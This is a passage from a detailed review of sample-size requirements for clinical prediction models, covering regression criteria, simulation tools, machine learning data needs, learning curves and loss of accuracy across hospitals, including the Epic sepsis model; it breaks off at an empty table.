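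Dhiman and colleagues could calculate a minimum sample size for 94 studies, and 69 of them (73%) fell below it. Twenty-four of the 94 had too few patients to estimate the overall risk to within five percentage points. The typical study was short by 75 events. Across all 119 studies, the median development dataset had 603 patients, and the median number of events was 100 in the 97 studies with a usable count.

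Nearly half of the 119 teams split their data into development and test sets. However, using all the available patients for development would have brought only one more study up to the minimum sample size, so most of the datasets were too small from the start.

The 73% may be an underestimate because, when a paper did not give the number of parameters, Dhiman and colleagues used the smallest number consistent with its list of predictors. Riley and colleagues' formulas had appeared in a journal issue only 16 months before the studies were published, so many of the teams would have planned their work without them. The review therefore shows how often datasets were large enough, but it is poor evidence of whether researchers follow the newer guidance.

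Five studies met the rule of ten, with at least 10 events per parameter, but had too few patients by the newer criteria. Another seven had enough patients by those criteria but fewer than 10 events per parameter.

The median AUROC was 0.84 in studies that met the minimum sample size and 0.83 in those that did not. This small difference does not show that small samples are harmless, because only the apparent AUROC, which overfitting inflates, was available for 21 of the 94 studies. Dhiman and colleagues also used each study's AUROC to calculate its minimum sample size. A higher AUROC lowers the minimum, so studies with inflated results were more likely to meet it.

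Calibration would be a better guide to overfitting, but only nine of the 119 studies reported a calibration slope. All nine reported it for the development data, where it is a poor guide to how the model will perform in new patients.

### How much depends on the assumed R²?

The required sample size depends heavily on the expected R². For the long-stay model with 30 parameters, the minimum is 2,694 patients if R² is expected to be 15% of its maximum. The minimum rises to 4,118 at 10% and falls to 1,268 at 30%. A team that uses an inflated R² from an overfitted model will therefore recruit too few patients and may produce another overfitted model.

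Riley and colleagues advise choosing a cautious value and describe 15% as conservative, but it may be too high for length of stay. The frailty scores in the all-admission review had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.72, so a long-stay model with similar predictors might not reach 15%.

The shrinkage formula also underestimates the sample size needed for models with high discrimination. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (Pavlou, Omar and Ambler, 2025) reports that the formula's sample size may need to increase by about 20% at an AUROC of 0.8, 50% at 0.85 and 100% at 0.9. The formula relies on an approximation that works best when patients' predicted risks are fairly similar. When predicted risks range widely, the approximation overestimates the calibration slope, so the calculated sample size is too small.

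Pavlou and colleagues correct for this by entering a lower AUROC. For a model with 10 predictors, an outcome in 10% of patients and an expected AUROC of 0.85, they enter 0.804, which increases the required sample size by 42%. The case-finding model has an implied AUROC of 0.83, so its minimum of 29,350 patients may also be too low. The size of any increase is uncertain, because the correction became smaller as the outcome became rarer, and they did not test outcomes that affect fewer than 10% of patients.

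### A target met only on average

As the previous section showed, the calibration slope can vary widely between models built from samples of the recommended size, even if it averages about 0.9.

Pavlou and colleagues measured this variation in simulations with an outcome in 10% of patients and an AUROC of 0.7. They counted a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 as acceptable. At the sample size that gave a median slope of 0.9, a model with four predictors had a 54% chance of an acceptable slope, compared with 73% for 12 predictors and about 80% for 20.

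The simpler models were less reliable because the shrinkage criterion sets the sample size in proportion to the number of parameters, which gives them smaller samples. With few patients, the slope varies a lot from one sample to the next, even if its average is on target.

Pavlou and colleagues needed 2.7 times as many patients as the usual criterion requires to give the four-predictor model an 80% chance of an acceptable calibration slope. With 18 or more predictors, the two sample sizes were similar. A long-stay score with four parameters would need 360 patients under the usual criterion, or about 970 if the same multiplier applied. The 30-parameter version would need little or no such increase.

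They also tested the method on records of 16,679 patients who had heart valve surgery, about 7% of whom died in hospital. A model with 11 predictors needed 2,250 patients to meet the usual target and 2,740 to have an 80% chance of an acceptable slope. They drew repeated samples of each size, built a model in each, and tested it on the remaining patients. The median slopes and the proportion of acceptable ones were close to the calculated values.

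Penalisation, which shrinks a model's coefficients, can make the model more likely to perform well, but Pavlou and colleagues do not generally recommend using it to justify a smaller sample. In their simulations with 10 predictors, it reduced the required sample from 2,460 patients to about 2,000. The benefit was much smaller in models with very few predictors. They advise calculating the sample size for an unpenalised model, then applying penalisation anyway unless the model has very few predictors.

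### Missing values

These formulas all assume complete data. Martin, Bladon and colleagues simulated 240 scenarios to estimate how many extra patients are needed when values are missing. In the scenarios they describe in most detail, a model built from the minimum of 897 complete records had a 53% chance of a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. When 40% to 60% of patients had at least one missing value, the chance fell below 40%. At 60%, a model built using multiple imputation, which creates several plausible versions of the missing data, needed about twice the minimum sample to regain the 53% chance.

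As a rough adjustment for missing data, Martin and colleagues suggest dividing the minimum sample size by the proportion of patients with complete data. If 40% of admissions lacked at least one predictor value, the long-stay model would need 2,694 / 0.6, or 4,490 admissions. The right increase depends on the data and the method of filling in missing values, so they prefer a simulation designed for the planned study.

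One such simulation was for a model of death in intensive care, with 21 parameters and 22% of the data missing. The standard formula gave a minimum of 2,836 patients, but with that many, the chance of a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1 was below 45% for every method of handling missing data. With 5,672 patients, the chance was above 70% for every method except dropping patients with incomplete records.

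Developers also need to know whether clinicians will have complete data when they use the model, because models performed worse in the simulations when predictions relied on incomplete data.

### Precise risks for individuals and subgroups

One patient's prediction can be imprecise at the minimum sample size. With 2,694 admissions and 30 parameters, the approximate formula from the previous section gives the errors in the coefficients a variance (E) of about 0.07 on the log-odds scale. For a typical patient with a true risk of 20%, 95% of the predictions from different samples would therefore fall between about 13% and 30%. Quadrupling the sample to about 10,800 admissions would narrow the range to about 16% to 24%.

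Newer methods let developers set a target for this kind of precision. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a general framework that Riley, Whittle and colleagues published in 2025. Developers simulate a large population, draw many samples of a proposed size and build a model from each. They then examine how much individual predictions, calibration, fairness between groups and net benefit vary from model to model, and increase the sample size until the variation is acceptable.

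Subgroups can require large samples too. Suppose 5% of admissions come from nursing homes and the hospital wants to estimate the average risk in this group to within five percentage points. If 20% of these patients have long stays, the developers need 246 nursing home patients, or about 4,920 admissions in total, well above the overall minimum of 2,694. Even if the estimated average is accurate, the model's coefficients may fit these patients less well than others.

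Simulation methods still depend on assumptions, and different tools can produce very different sample sizes. Shamsutdinova and colleagues applied several methods to a model with 10 predictors, an AUROC of 0.82 and an outcome in 6.3% of patients. For logistic regression, the required sample ranged from about 200 to 6,000 patients, largely because the methods used different targets, such as the AUROC, the calibration slope or the average error in predicted risks.

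But the sample sizes differed even between two programs with the same type of target, a high chance of a calibration slope of at least 0.9. Shamsutdinova and colleagues' own package, pmsims, gave 3,510 patients, while Pavlou and colleagues' package, samplesizedev, gave 940. Shamsutdinova and colleagues call the two packages' results comparable, which is fair for their other two examples (4,198 against 5,047, and 1,439 against 1,857) but not for this one.

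Existing tools also do not work well for related observations, such as repeated admissions of one patient or admissions to the same hospital, which share staff and discharge practices. A dataset of 2,694 admissions from a few hundred frequently readmitted patients could therefore be much too small for developing the long-stay model.

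## Do machine learning models need more patients, and when does more data stop helping?

The sample size formulas for regression use the number of candidate parameters, which developers can count before they see the data. They cannot do this for a random forest, a gradient boosting model or a neural network, because the form of these models depends on the data. These models usually need more patients than a regression with the same predictors, but how many more depends on the method, its settings and the accuracy required.

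### Why flexible methods need more data

A logistic regression includes only the curves and interactions (effects that depend on another predictor) that its developers specify. Suppose living alone lengthens hospital stays only for patients over 80. A regression without a term for this interaction estimates one average effect of living alone across all patients. A tree-based method can find the pattern by splitting patients first by age and then by whether they live alone.

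To find such patterns, the method has to search many combinations of predictors. Thirty predictors form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and in a small dataset some will look important by chance. The search also divides the data into smaller groups. If 5% of 2,694 admissions are people over 80 who live alone, the method has to estimate their risk from about 135 patients. A tree with 15 levels of splits can have up to 32,768 final groups, so many of them may contain a single patient.

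Barreñada and colleagues found that a patient's predicted risk of ovarian cancer varied more from one training sample to another with tree-based models than with logistic regression. This variation also fell more slowly for the tree-based models as the samples grew.

Flexibility can still help. If the interaction is real, a regression without the right term will never capture it, however many records are used. A flexible method may therefore do worse than regression in a small dataset and better in a large one.

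### Where the "data hungry" claim comes from

The claim that machine learning needs about 10 times as much data goes back to a simulation by van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*. They started with 1,282 patients with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with traumatic brain injury and 3,181 with minor head injury. They copied each patient's record six to 20 times to make datasets of 17,310 to 25,640 records, and used known models to generate new outcomes. They then fitted five methods to samples of increasing size and tested each model on records they had set aside.

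A sample was considered large enough when optimism in the AUROC fell below 0.01. In most scenarios, logistic regression reached this point with 14 to 127 events per variable, depending on the dataset. Random forests, neural networks and support vector machines often remained above this threshold even with over 200 events per variable. In the cancer data, the random forest needed 850 events per variable, and it met the target only when another random forest had generated the outcomes.

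Random forests do badly when judged by optimism, the gap between apparent and real performance. With default settings, a forest nearly memorises its development patients, so its apparent AUROC is close to 1 whatever the sample size, and the gap stays wide even if the forest predicts well in new patients. Van der Ploeg and colleagues found that random forests and logistic regression performed about equally well in the validation data. The simulation is good evidence that readers should ignore a forest's apparent AUROC, but weaker evidence that a forest needs 10 times as many patients to match a regression.

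### Regression and machine learning compared on real data

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covered 71 studies, published between January 2016 and August 2017, that applied both machine learning and logistic regression to the same clinical problem. The studies had a median of 1,250 patients, 19 candidate predictors and eight events per predictor.

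Christodoulou and colleagues analysed the review's 282 AUROC comparisons on the log-odds scale. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference between machine learning and regression was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.18). In the other 137, machine learning was ahead by an average of 0.34. If the regression had an AUROC of 0.75, a lead of 0.34 would put machine learning at about 0.81.

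Most of the biased comparisons had validation problems. Some teams tuned their models or selected predictors using all the patients, including those they later used for testing. This favours flexible methods, which have more settings to tune.

The result does not rule out a benefit from machine learning. If regression has an AUROC of 0.75, the confidence interval from the low-bias comparisons puts the AUROC for machine learning between about 0.71 and 0.78. Eight events per predictor is also far too few for a method that may need hundreds, so the review mostly compared the methods under conditions where flexible ones should do worst. Because 79% of the studies did not address calibration, the review also does not establish which approach gave more accurate risks.

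Developers have often used the most flexible methods with the fewest events per predictor. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* reviewed 62 publications from 2019, whose models were developed with a median of 647 patients and 195 events. Regression models had a median of 8 events per predictor, other machine learning models 3.4, and ensembles such as random forests 1.7.

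A later review, *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model* (Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues, 2025), compared oncology studies that used machine learning, all published in December 2022, with the minimum sample size for regression. Only one of the 36 studies justified its sample size. Tsegaye and colleagues could calculate a minimum for 17 studies, and five of those studies met it. The median shortfall was 302 events, and it would be larger if machine learning needs more data than regression.

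Large record databases let researchers compare models without being limited by small samples. In *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*, John, Kim and colleagues (2024) used logistic regression, extreme gradient boosting and two kinds of neural network to build models to predict the onset of dementia, lung cancer and bipolar disorder. They developed the models on up to six databases and tested them on up to 11, from North America, Europe and Asia. The largest dementia dataset had 7.8 million people and 306,923 cases.

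Logistic regression and gradient boosting generally had higher AUROCs than the neural networks, especially outside the development database. They were also better calibrated. Learning curves suggested that the neural networks needed substantially more data to perform as well.

The researchers reduced each person's past year to a list of diagnoses and drugs, marked as present or absent, which removed information about the order of events that the neural networks could have used. Some datasets also had few cases. One lung cancer dataset had only 21 cases among 45,765 people.

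### How to read a learning curve

A learning curve shows how a model's performance on a fixed set of held-out patients changes as its training sample grows, so it avoids the main weakness of the association that Hama and colleagues found across studies.

Most curves rise steeply and then flatten, and a power law usually fits them well:

AUROC = A − b × x^(−c)

Here x is the number of events, A is the level that the curve approaches, and b and c determine how far below A it starts and how fast it climbs. Suppose the long-stay model has A = 0.80, b = 0.8 and c = 0.5:

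| Long stays in the training data | Admissions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 0.720 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 0.760 |
| 1,600 | 8,000 | 0.780 |
| 6,400 | 32,000 | 0.790 |
| 25,600 | 128,000 | 0.795 |

Each fourfold increase in admissions halves the distance to 0.80. Going from 500 to 2,000 admissions gains 0.04, but going from 32,000 to 128,000 gains only 0.005. The curve never flattens completely, so researchers have to decide how small a gain to ignore.

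John, Kors and colleagues (2020), in *How little data do we need for patient-level prediction?*, produced 227 such curves from three US insurance claims databases. They used lasso regression to predict 81 combinations of patient group and outcome, such as stroke in people with high blood pressure, and added 100 events at a time up to a maximum of 20,000. For each curve, they found the smallest sample whose AUROC was within a chosen margin of the AUROC for the full training data:

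| Accepted loss of AUROC | Median reduction in sample size | Median reduction in number of predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| 0.005 | 37.3% | 32.2% |
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 48.2% |
| 0.02 | 78.5% | 68.3% |

The lasso kept a median of 588 predictors when trained on all the data, compared with 181 at the loosest margin. The smaller models are easier to use because a hospital is more likely to have all of their predictors available.

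The target AUROC depends on the size of the dataset, so these percentages are not a general guide to how much data is enough. In the long-stay example, a team with 6,400 events has an AUROC of 0.79 and could accept 0.78, which takes 1,600 events. A team with 1,600 events has 0.78 and could accept 0.77, which takes about 710. The second team would call 710 events adequate, although its curve is still rising. Some of the 227 real curves had not levelled off either.

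Individual predictions can keep getting more stable after the AUROC levels off. When Barreñada and colleagues enlarged only the training sample, from 400 to 10,000 patients, the average share of models that disagreed with the majority about a patient's treatment fell from 6% to 1%.

The level at which performance plateaus depends on the predictors and the method. If a long-stay model levels off at 0.80, another 100,000 admissions will add little, but information about home support might improve performance at every sample size. More records can even make a model worse if they come from sources that measure predictors less consistently, so Barreñada and colleagues advise developers to prioritize data quality over quantity.

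### How many records does each method need?

In *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, Silvey and Liu (2024) drew learning curves for four methods on 16 public datasets, each with 70,000 to 1 million records. They recorded the sample size at which each method came within 0.02 of its AUROC on the full dataset. In one dataset, on length of stay, the less common outcome occurred in 2.1% of the 318,438 records.

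| Method | Records needed, median of 16 datasets | Records needed, length-of-stay data | AUROC at that size | AUROC with all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 696 | 2,555 | 0.878 | 0.898 |
| Random forest | 3,404 | 15,381 | 0.895 | 0.915 |
| Extreme gradient boosting | 9,960 | 18,239 | 0.897 | 0.917 |
| Neural network | 12,298 | 14,085 | 0.881 | 0.901 |

Each method had its own target, so the table does not show that regression gives the same result with less data. In the length-of-stay data, gradient boosting needed about 18,000 records to reach 0.897, roughly the best regression achieved with all the records. Gradient boosting's advantage would appear only in larger datasets, and it was 0.019 with all the records.

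Using the full data, gradient boosting had an AUROC 0.028 higher than regression on average across the 16 datasets. This probably overstates the gain in real records, because half of the datasets were artificial, generated from smaller real ones, and all the differences above 0.025 came from these. In two real surveys of heart disease, the differences were 0.005 and 0.006.

The number of records needed fell by 4% to 7% for every percentage point added to the share of the less common outcome. Silvey and Liu did not assess calibration, and they left most settings at their defaults, so careful tuning could change the sample sizes.

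The strongest disagreement comes from Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data*. They tuned random forests and two kinds of gradient boosting on samples from 13 health datasets, each with about 250,000 to 4.7 million usable records. They concluded that the Riley criteria greatly overestimate the sample sizes these methods need and should not serve as a minimum. For one covid-19 dataset, gradient boosting met their target with 670 records, while the regression formula gave 19,168.

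However, their target was much looser, because they accepted a model whose AUROC was 80% to 90% of the value achieved with the full dataset. At 85%, a model that could reach 0.80 with all the data would pass with 0.68. Since chance is 0.5, that model would lose 40% of its ability to rank patients better than chance. The rarer outcome in the covid-19 dataset affected about 1 person in 68, so 670 records would contain only about 10 events, too few to estimate even the average risk reliably. The study also did not measure calibration or the stability of predictions.

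Mitsakakis and colleagues found that general sample size formulas for machine learning can fail badly on new datasets. They applied Silvey and Liu's equations, which were fitted to 16 datasets, to 13 datasets of their own. The estimates for gradient boosting ranged from 59,595 records to more than 10²⁶.

### Planning a sample by simulation

Simulation replaces the general formula with a trial run of the planned study. The pmsims package by Shamsutdinova and colleagues does this in four steps, shown here for a long-stay model:

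1. The developers describe the data, the modelling method and the performance they want. They might expect an AUROC of 0.75 in a very large sample and accept a loss of 0.02, which sets the target at 0.73.
2. They adjust the simulated data until the outcome is as common as in the hospital and the method reaches 0.75 in large samples.
3. The program creates datasets of different sizes, builds a model in each and tests it on separate simulated patients. It estimates a learning curve as it goes and concentrates later runs near the sizes most likely to meet the target.
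4. It reports the smallest sample size at which at least 80% of the models reach 0.73.

The last step uses what Shamsutdinova and colleagues call an assurance criterion, like Pavlou and colleagues' target of an 80% chance of an acceptable calibration slope. This criterion matters most for methods whose results vary widely between samples, such as deep neural networks.

In three case studies that applied several planning methods, machine learning needed about five to ten times as many patients as logistic regression, with estimates from 2,000 to tens of thousands. Some of these estimates came from Silvey and Liu's calculator and the simulation by van der Ploeg and colleagues, so they don't independently support the earlier studies. The standard version of pmsims covers regression models, and developers have to write their own code to add other types.

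The framework outlined in the previous section (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026, *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*) has 10 steps. Developers first list the candidate predictors (step 1) and specify how these predictors vary together, ideally from real or synthetic records (step 2). They then write down a reference model, which serves as the truth in the simulation (step 3), and use it to generate outcomes for at least 100,000 patients (step 4).

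Next, they generate a development dataset of the proposed size (step 5), build a model exactly as they plan to in the real study, including any tuning (step 6), and apply it to the large population (step 7). They compare the new model's performance with the reference model's, overall and in subgroups (step 8). They repeat steps 5 to 8 about 1,000 times (step 9), then try other sample sizes and reference models (step 10).

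Riley and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts complications in women with pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure. About 68% of the women had complications, and the reference model had 10 parameters and an AUROC of 0.76. The usual regression criteria gave a minimum sample size of 456 women.

| Method | Average calibration slope, 75 women | Average calibration slope, 456 women | AUROC, 75 women | AUROC, 456 women | Chance of a slope of 0.9 to 1.1, 456 women |
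|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 36% |
| Lasso | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53% |
| Random forest, 3 levels | 0.97 | 1.63 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0% |
| Random forest, 15 levels | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0% |
| Gradient boosting, 15 levels | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0% |

With six times as many women, the calibration slope for gradient boosting rose only from 0.18 to 0.22. Its deep trees kept producing extreme predictions, so changing the settings would probably help more than recruiting a few hundred more women. With 456 women, the shallow forest's predictions were too close to the average.

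The example favours regression because the reference model was a logistic regression without interactions, so the flexible methods searched for patterns that did not exist. Developers who expect interactions can add them to the reference model, but they seldom know how strong the interactions will be, and the required sample size depends on their strength.

Even for regression, 456 women were not always enough. Riley and colleagues found that a form of ridge regression needed about 1,000 women to have a 90% chance of a calibration slope between 0.85 and 1.15.

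### Can pre-training replace labelled patients?

Pre-training lets a model learn from patients whose outcome is unknown or irrelevant to the task. Developers train a neural network on millions of records to predict hidden or future codes, which teaches it how diagnoses and treatments tend to occur together. They then fine-tune it on a smaller group of patients whose outcome they know, called labelled patients.

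Two early models adapted BERT, a neural network designed for text. *BEHRT* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2020) used records from 1.6 million British patients to predict 301 conditions. *Med-BERT* (Rasmy, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) trained a model on records from 28 million US patients, then fine-tuned it to predict pancreatic cancer and heart failure in people with diabetes. With few labelled patients, the fine-tuned model could match the AUROC of a neural network trained from scratch on 10 times as many. The reduction in labelled patients needed would probably be smaller relative to logistic regression, which needs less data to begin with.

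Newer models are much larger. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients in Cosmos, a database of US health systems that use Epic's record software. Performance improved predictably as the researchers increased data and model size together. The models simulate a patient's possible futures and count how many include the outcome, so they need no labelled patients for a new task. On 78 tasks, they generally matched or outperformed models built for each task.

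This approach needs many more simulations when the outcome is rare. If a patient's risk is 1 in 200, a run of 100 simulated futures will usually contain one case or none, so the program has to generate thousands to tell a risk of 0.5% from one of 1%. The researchers tested the models on Cosmos records, so the results do not show how the models would perform in a health system outside the network.

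*A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model for electronic health records* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) adapted a model pre-trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients to records from a children's hospital in Toronto and to MIMIC-IV, a dataset from Boston. After further pre-training on local records, the model needed less than 1% of the labelled examples to match gradient boosting trained on all of them. The study shows that hospitals can reuse what a model has learned elsewhere, but it did not test a finished model unchanged, because each site still used its own labelled patients to fit the final predictions.

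For the case-finding model, pre-training might therefore reduce the number of diagnosed patients needed to rank people by risk, but checking the predicted risks would still require cases. With 20 cases in 4,000 local records, the 95% confidence interval for the prevalence is about 0.3% to 0.8%, regardless of how many records the developers used for pre-training.

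## Why do models built on large datasets lose accuracy in other hospitals?

A model can do worse in a new hospital than its developers reported for two reasons. First, the developers may not have corrected their accuracy estimate for overfitting, in which case the model would also do worse than reported in new patients at their own hospital. Second, the two hospitals may differ in their patients or in how staff treat them and record their data. Including more patients from the first hospital reduces overfitting but does not change the differences between the hospitals.

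By the rough formula given earlier, a long-stay model with 20 parameters and 30,000 admissions should have a calibration slope above 0.99 in new patients from its own hospital. If its slope is 0.7 in another hospital, overfitting is unlikely to be the reason.

### What differs between hospitals

Case mix is the range of patients a hospital sees, including how common the outcome is. A different case mix can change what a predictor means. In a general hospital, three admissions in the past year often indicate frailty. In a cancer hospital, many patients have had three planned admissions for chemotherapy, so the long-stay model would overestimate their risk.

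Diagnosis coding can differ widely between databases. *Development and validation of a patient-level model to predict dementia* (John, Fridgeirsson and colleagues, 2024) lists the diagnoses of people aged 55 to 84 in five databases. Codes for hyperlipidaemia (high blood fats) appear for 64% of people in a US insurance database but only 9% in German practice records, although the two groups are similar in age. Much of that gap must come from how doctors record and bill. A model that treats a missing code as a sign of good health will get the risk wrong for many of the German patients.

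A model that uses the presence of a test as a predictor can lose accuracy in hospitals with different testing habits. Suppose doctors at the first hospital measure lactate, a blood marker of severe illness, only when they are worried, and having the test adds 1 to a patient's predicted log-odds. If the second hospital measures lactate in everyone on arrival, a patient whose risk the model would otherwise correctly predict as 10% gets a prediction of 23%.

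Differences in treatment can also make a coefficient wrong for another hospital. Suppose a model of length of stay is built at a hospital that operates on hip fractures after three days. At a hospital that operates the next morning, a fracture adds less to the stay than the model predicts.

Hospitals may also record the outcome differently. Some close the admission when a patient moves to a rehabilitation ward and open a new one. A 20-day stay is then recorded as one of six days and one of 14, and the first does not count as a long stay.

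All of these can change over time within one hospital. If surgeons start sending knee replacement patients home on the day of the operation, a model trained on older records will predict stays that are too long. When John and colleagues tested their dementia models on people from three later years, discrimination stayed stable but calibration declined slightly.

### A hospital where patients wait to go home

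Suppose the long-stay model comes from a hospital with its own home-care team, which arranges support within a day. A second hospital relies on an outside agency with a waiting list, so patients over 80 who live alone often stay another week after they are well enough to leave.

Among 1,000 admissions to the second hospital, 200 are patients over 80 who live alone. The model gives each of them a 25% risk of staying more than seven days, but half of them do. It also gives a 25% risk to another 200 patients, who have complex illnesses, and 10% to the remaining 600, and its predictions are accurate for both groups. In total, it predicts 160 long stays, but 210 occur.

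A million more admissions from the first hospital would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the 25% risk there more precise. The AUROC would not reveal the problem either. With the same mix of patients, it would rise from 0.63 at the first hospital to 0.70 at the second, because the patients whose risk the model underestimates were already in its higher-risk group.

### Why AUROC can fall when every risk is correct

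A model's AUROC can also fall while its calibration stays perfect. In the first section's example, 1,000 patients had true risks of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and a perfectly calibrated model had an AUROC of 0.73. Suppose another hospital admits only patients from the middle of this range, 500 with a risk of 10% and 500 with a risk of 20%. The model still gives every patient the correct risk, but its AUROC is 0.60 because the hospital has no patients at 5% or 40%, who were the easiest to tell apart.

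Researchers can estimate how much of a fall comes from this effect. They assume that all the predicted risks in the new hospital are correct and calculate the AUROC that would result:

model-based AUROC = Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)cᵢⱼ / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

The sums run over all pairs of different patients, i and j. Here p is a patient's predicted risk, and c is 1 if patient i has the higher predicted risk, ½ if the two risks are equal and 0 otherwise. Because the calculation uses no outcomes, the gap between the development AUROC and the model-based AUROC reflects case mix. Any further gap between the model-based AUROC and the observed AUROC reflects errors in the model.

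Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, applied this method to 104 models in a total of 158 tests on clinical trial data. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in the trials, and they attribute about half of the fall to the trials' narrower range of patients. For acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and unstable angina, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.70. The model-based AUROC, which is the value expected if the models' predictions were correct for the trial patients, was 0.71, so almost none of that fall came from errors in the models.

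Age often causes this effect. Riley and colleagues describe a model of coronary heart disease whose AUROC rose by about 0.05 for each five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages. In the dementia study, every model that used only age and sex did poorly on a US database of retirees, in which only 2% of people were aged 55 to 64, compared with 38% to 46% in the other four databases.

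### How much accuracy do models lose?

The broadest evidence for intensive care comes from *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025), which covers 572 studies of machine learning models that use routine data to predict death, sepsis or other deterioration within seven days. In 84 of the studies (15%), researchers tested the model in a hospital that had contributed no development data. The proportion rose from 7% in 2018 to 24% in 2022.

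AUROC fell by an average of 0.037 (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052). Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, and about half the models lost more than 0.05. The average is a poor guide to how badly a model might fail because it comes from a statistical method that gives little weight to extreme results.

Some of the drop in accuracy probably occurs because the starting AUROCs tend to be too high. When a study compared several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues used the one that had done best in the development data. The data also came from few places. Of the 84 studies, 70 used MIMIC, eICU (another public US database) or both, and 36 used no other data. MIMIC comes from a single hospital, so many of these tests show only whether a model works there.

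AUROC can also understate the loss of performance. In a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, the models' AUROCs fell only mildly at a new hospital. But the organisers also scored whether warnings came at a useful time, and on that measure the models did worse there than making no predictions.

In *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (2021), Wessler, Nelson and colleagues searched for external validations of 1,382 published cardiovascular models. They found 2,030, but 58% of the models had none. The median loss in discrimination was 11% of the c-statistic's margin above 0.5, equivalent to a fall from 0.77 to 0.74. The median loss was 4% when the new patients closely resembled the development patients, 9% when they were broadly similar and 17% when they were only distantly related.

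Models also lost about 10 percentage points less accuracy when their developers tested them in the original article than when unconnected researchers tested them. This may help explain why Gulati and colleagues, who ran all their tests themselves, found a median loss of 49% on the same scale. The narrow range of patients in their trials is another reason.

Good accuracy in one hospital is weak evidence that a model will be accurate in the next. Researchers have tested the logistic EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, 94 times and found AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.90. Part of that range is due to chance. The median validation in the review had 68 events, and with that number an AUROC of 0.73 has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way.

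John and colleagues trained dementia prediction models on up to a million people per database, and the models' learning curves had already flattened. The models still generally performed best on the database that supplied their training data. The researchers also tested two older models on the same five databases. The AUROC of the model by Walters and colleagues, built from British general practice records, fell from 0.84 in development to between 0.69 and 0.76. The AUROC of the model by Nori and colleagues fell from 0.69 to between 0.62 and 0.67.

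The Walters model lost accuracy partly because the new databases lacked some of its predictors, such as a score for social deprivation. The same group had earlier found that the model did markedly worse even on a database that includes its original records, where they could not fully reconstruct the model's predictors and start dates. *Discriminative performance of externally validated dementia risk prediction models* (Stephan, Brain and colleagues, 2026) pooled only tests in which every predictor was available, and the Walters model had an average AUROC of 0.79 in five such tests.

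The same review shows that a model can lose accuracy when researchers apply it to an age group it wasn't developed for. Researchers developed the CAIDE score by following Finns aged 39 to 64 for about 20 years, and it had an AUROC of 0.77. Its AUROC averaged 0.60 in 12 later tests, many of which involved people over 65 and only three to five years of follow-up. The AUROC was still at least 0.70 in two British cohorts that resembled the Finnish one.

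The newest results are less discouraging. *External validation of dementia risk prediction models in the EPIC-Norfolk cohort* (2026) covers 12 models in 25,423 people with up to 30 years of follow-up. CAIDE and the Walters score lost a moderate amount of accuracy, and both did worse in women. A model from UK Biobank, a large research cohort, kept an AUROC above 0.80 even though some of its predictors were missing.

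### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 at three sites. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model without independent validation, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *External validation shows Epic Sepsis Model is a poor predictor of sepsis*.

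In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and flagged 18% of all stays.

The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combines three studies with 922,754 patients or stays and reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65, below Epic's range. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Case mix could explain some of this, because patients are harder to rank by risk when most of them are very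 ill.

A more basic problem was that the first version used antibiotic orders as predictors, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an evaluation of 77,000 adults in which the model looked accurate mainly after clinicians had begun tests or treatment, when a warning is of little use to them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that published AUROCs for the first version range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. They vary partly because of differences in which predictions were counted.

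Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses gradient boosting instead of regression, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

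| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
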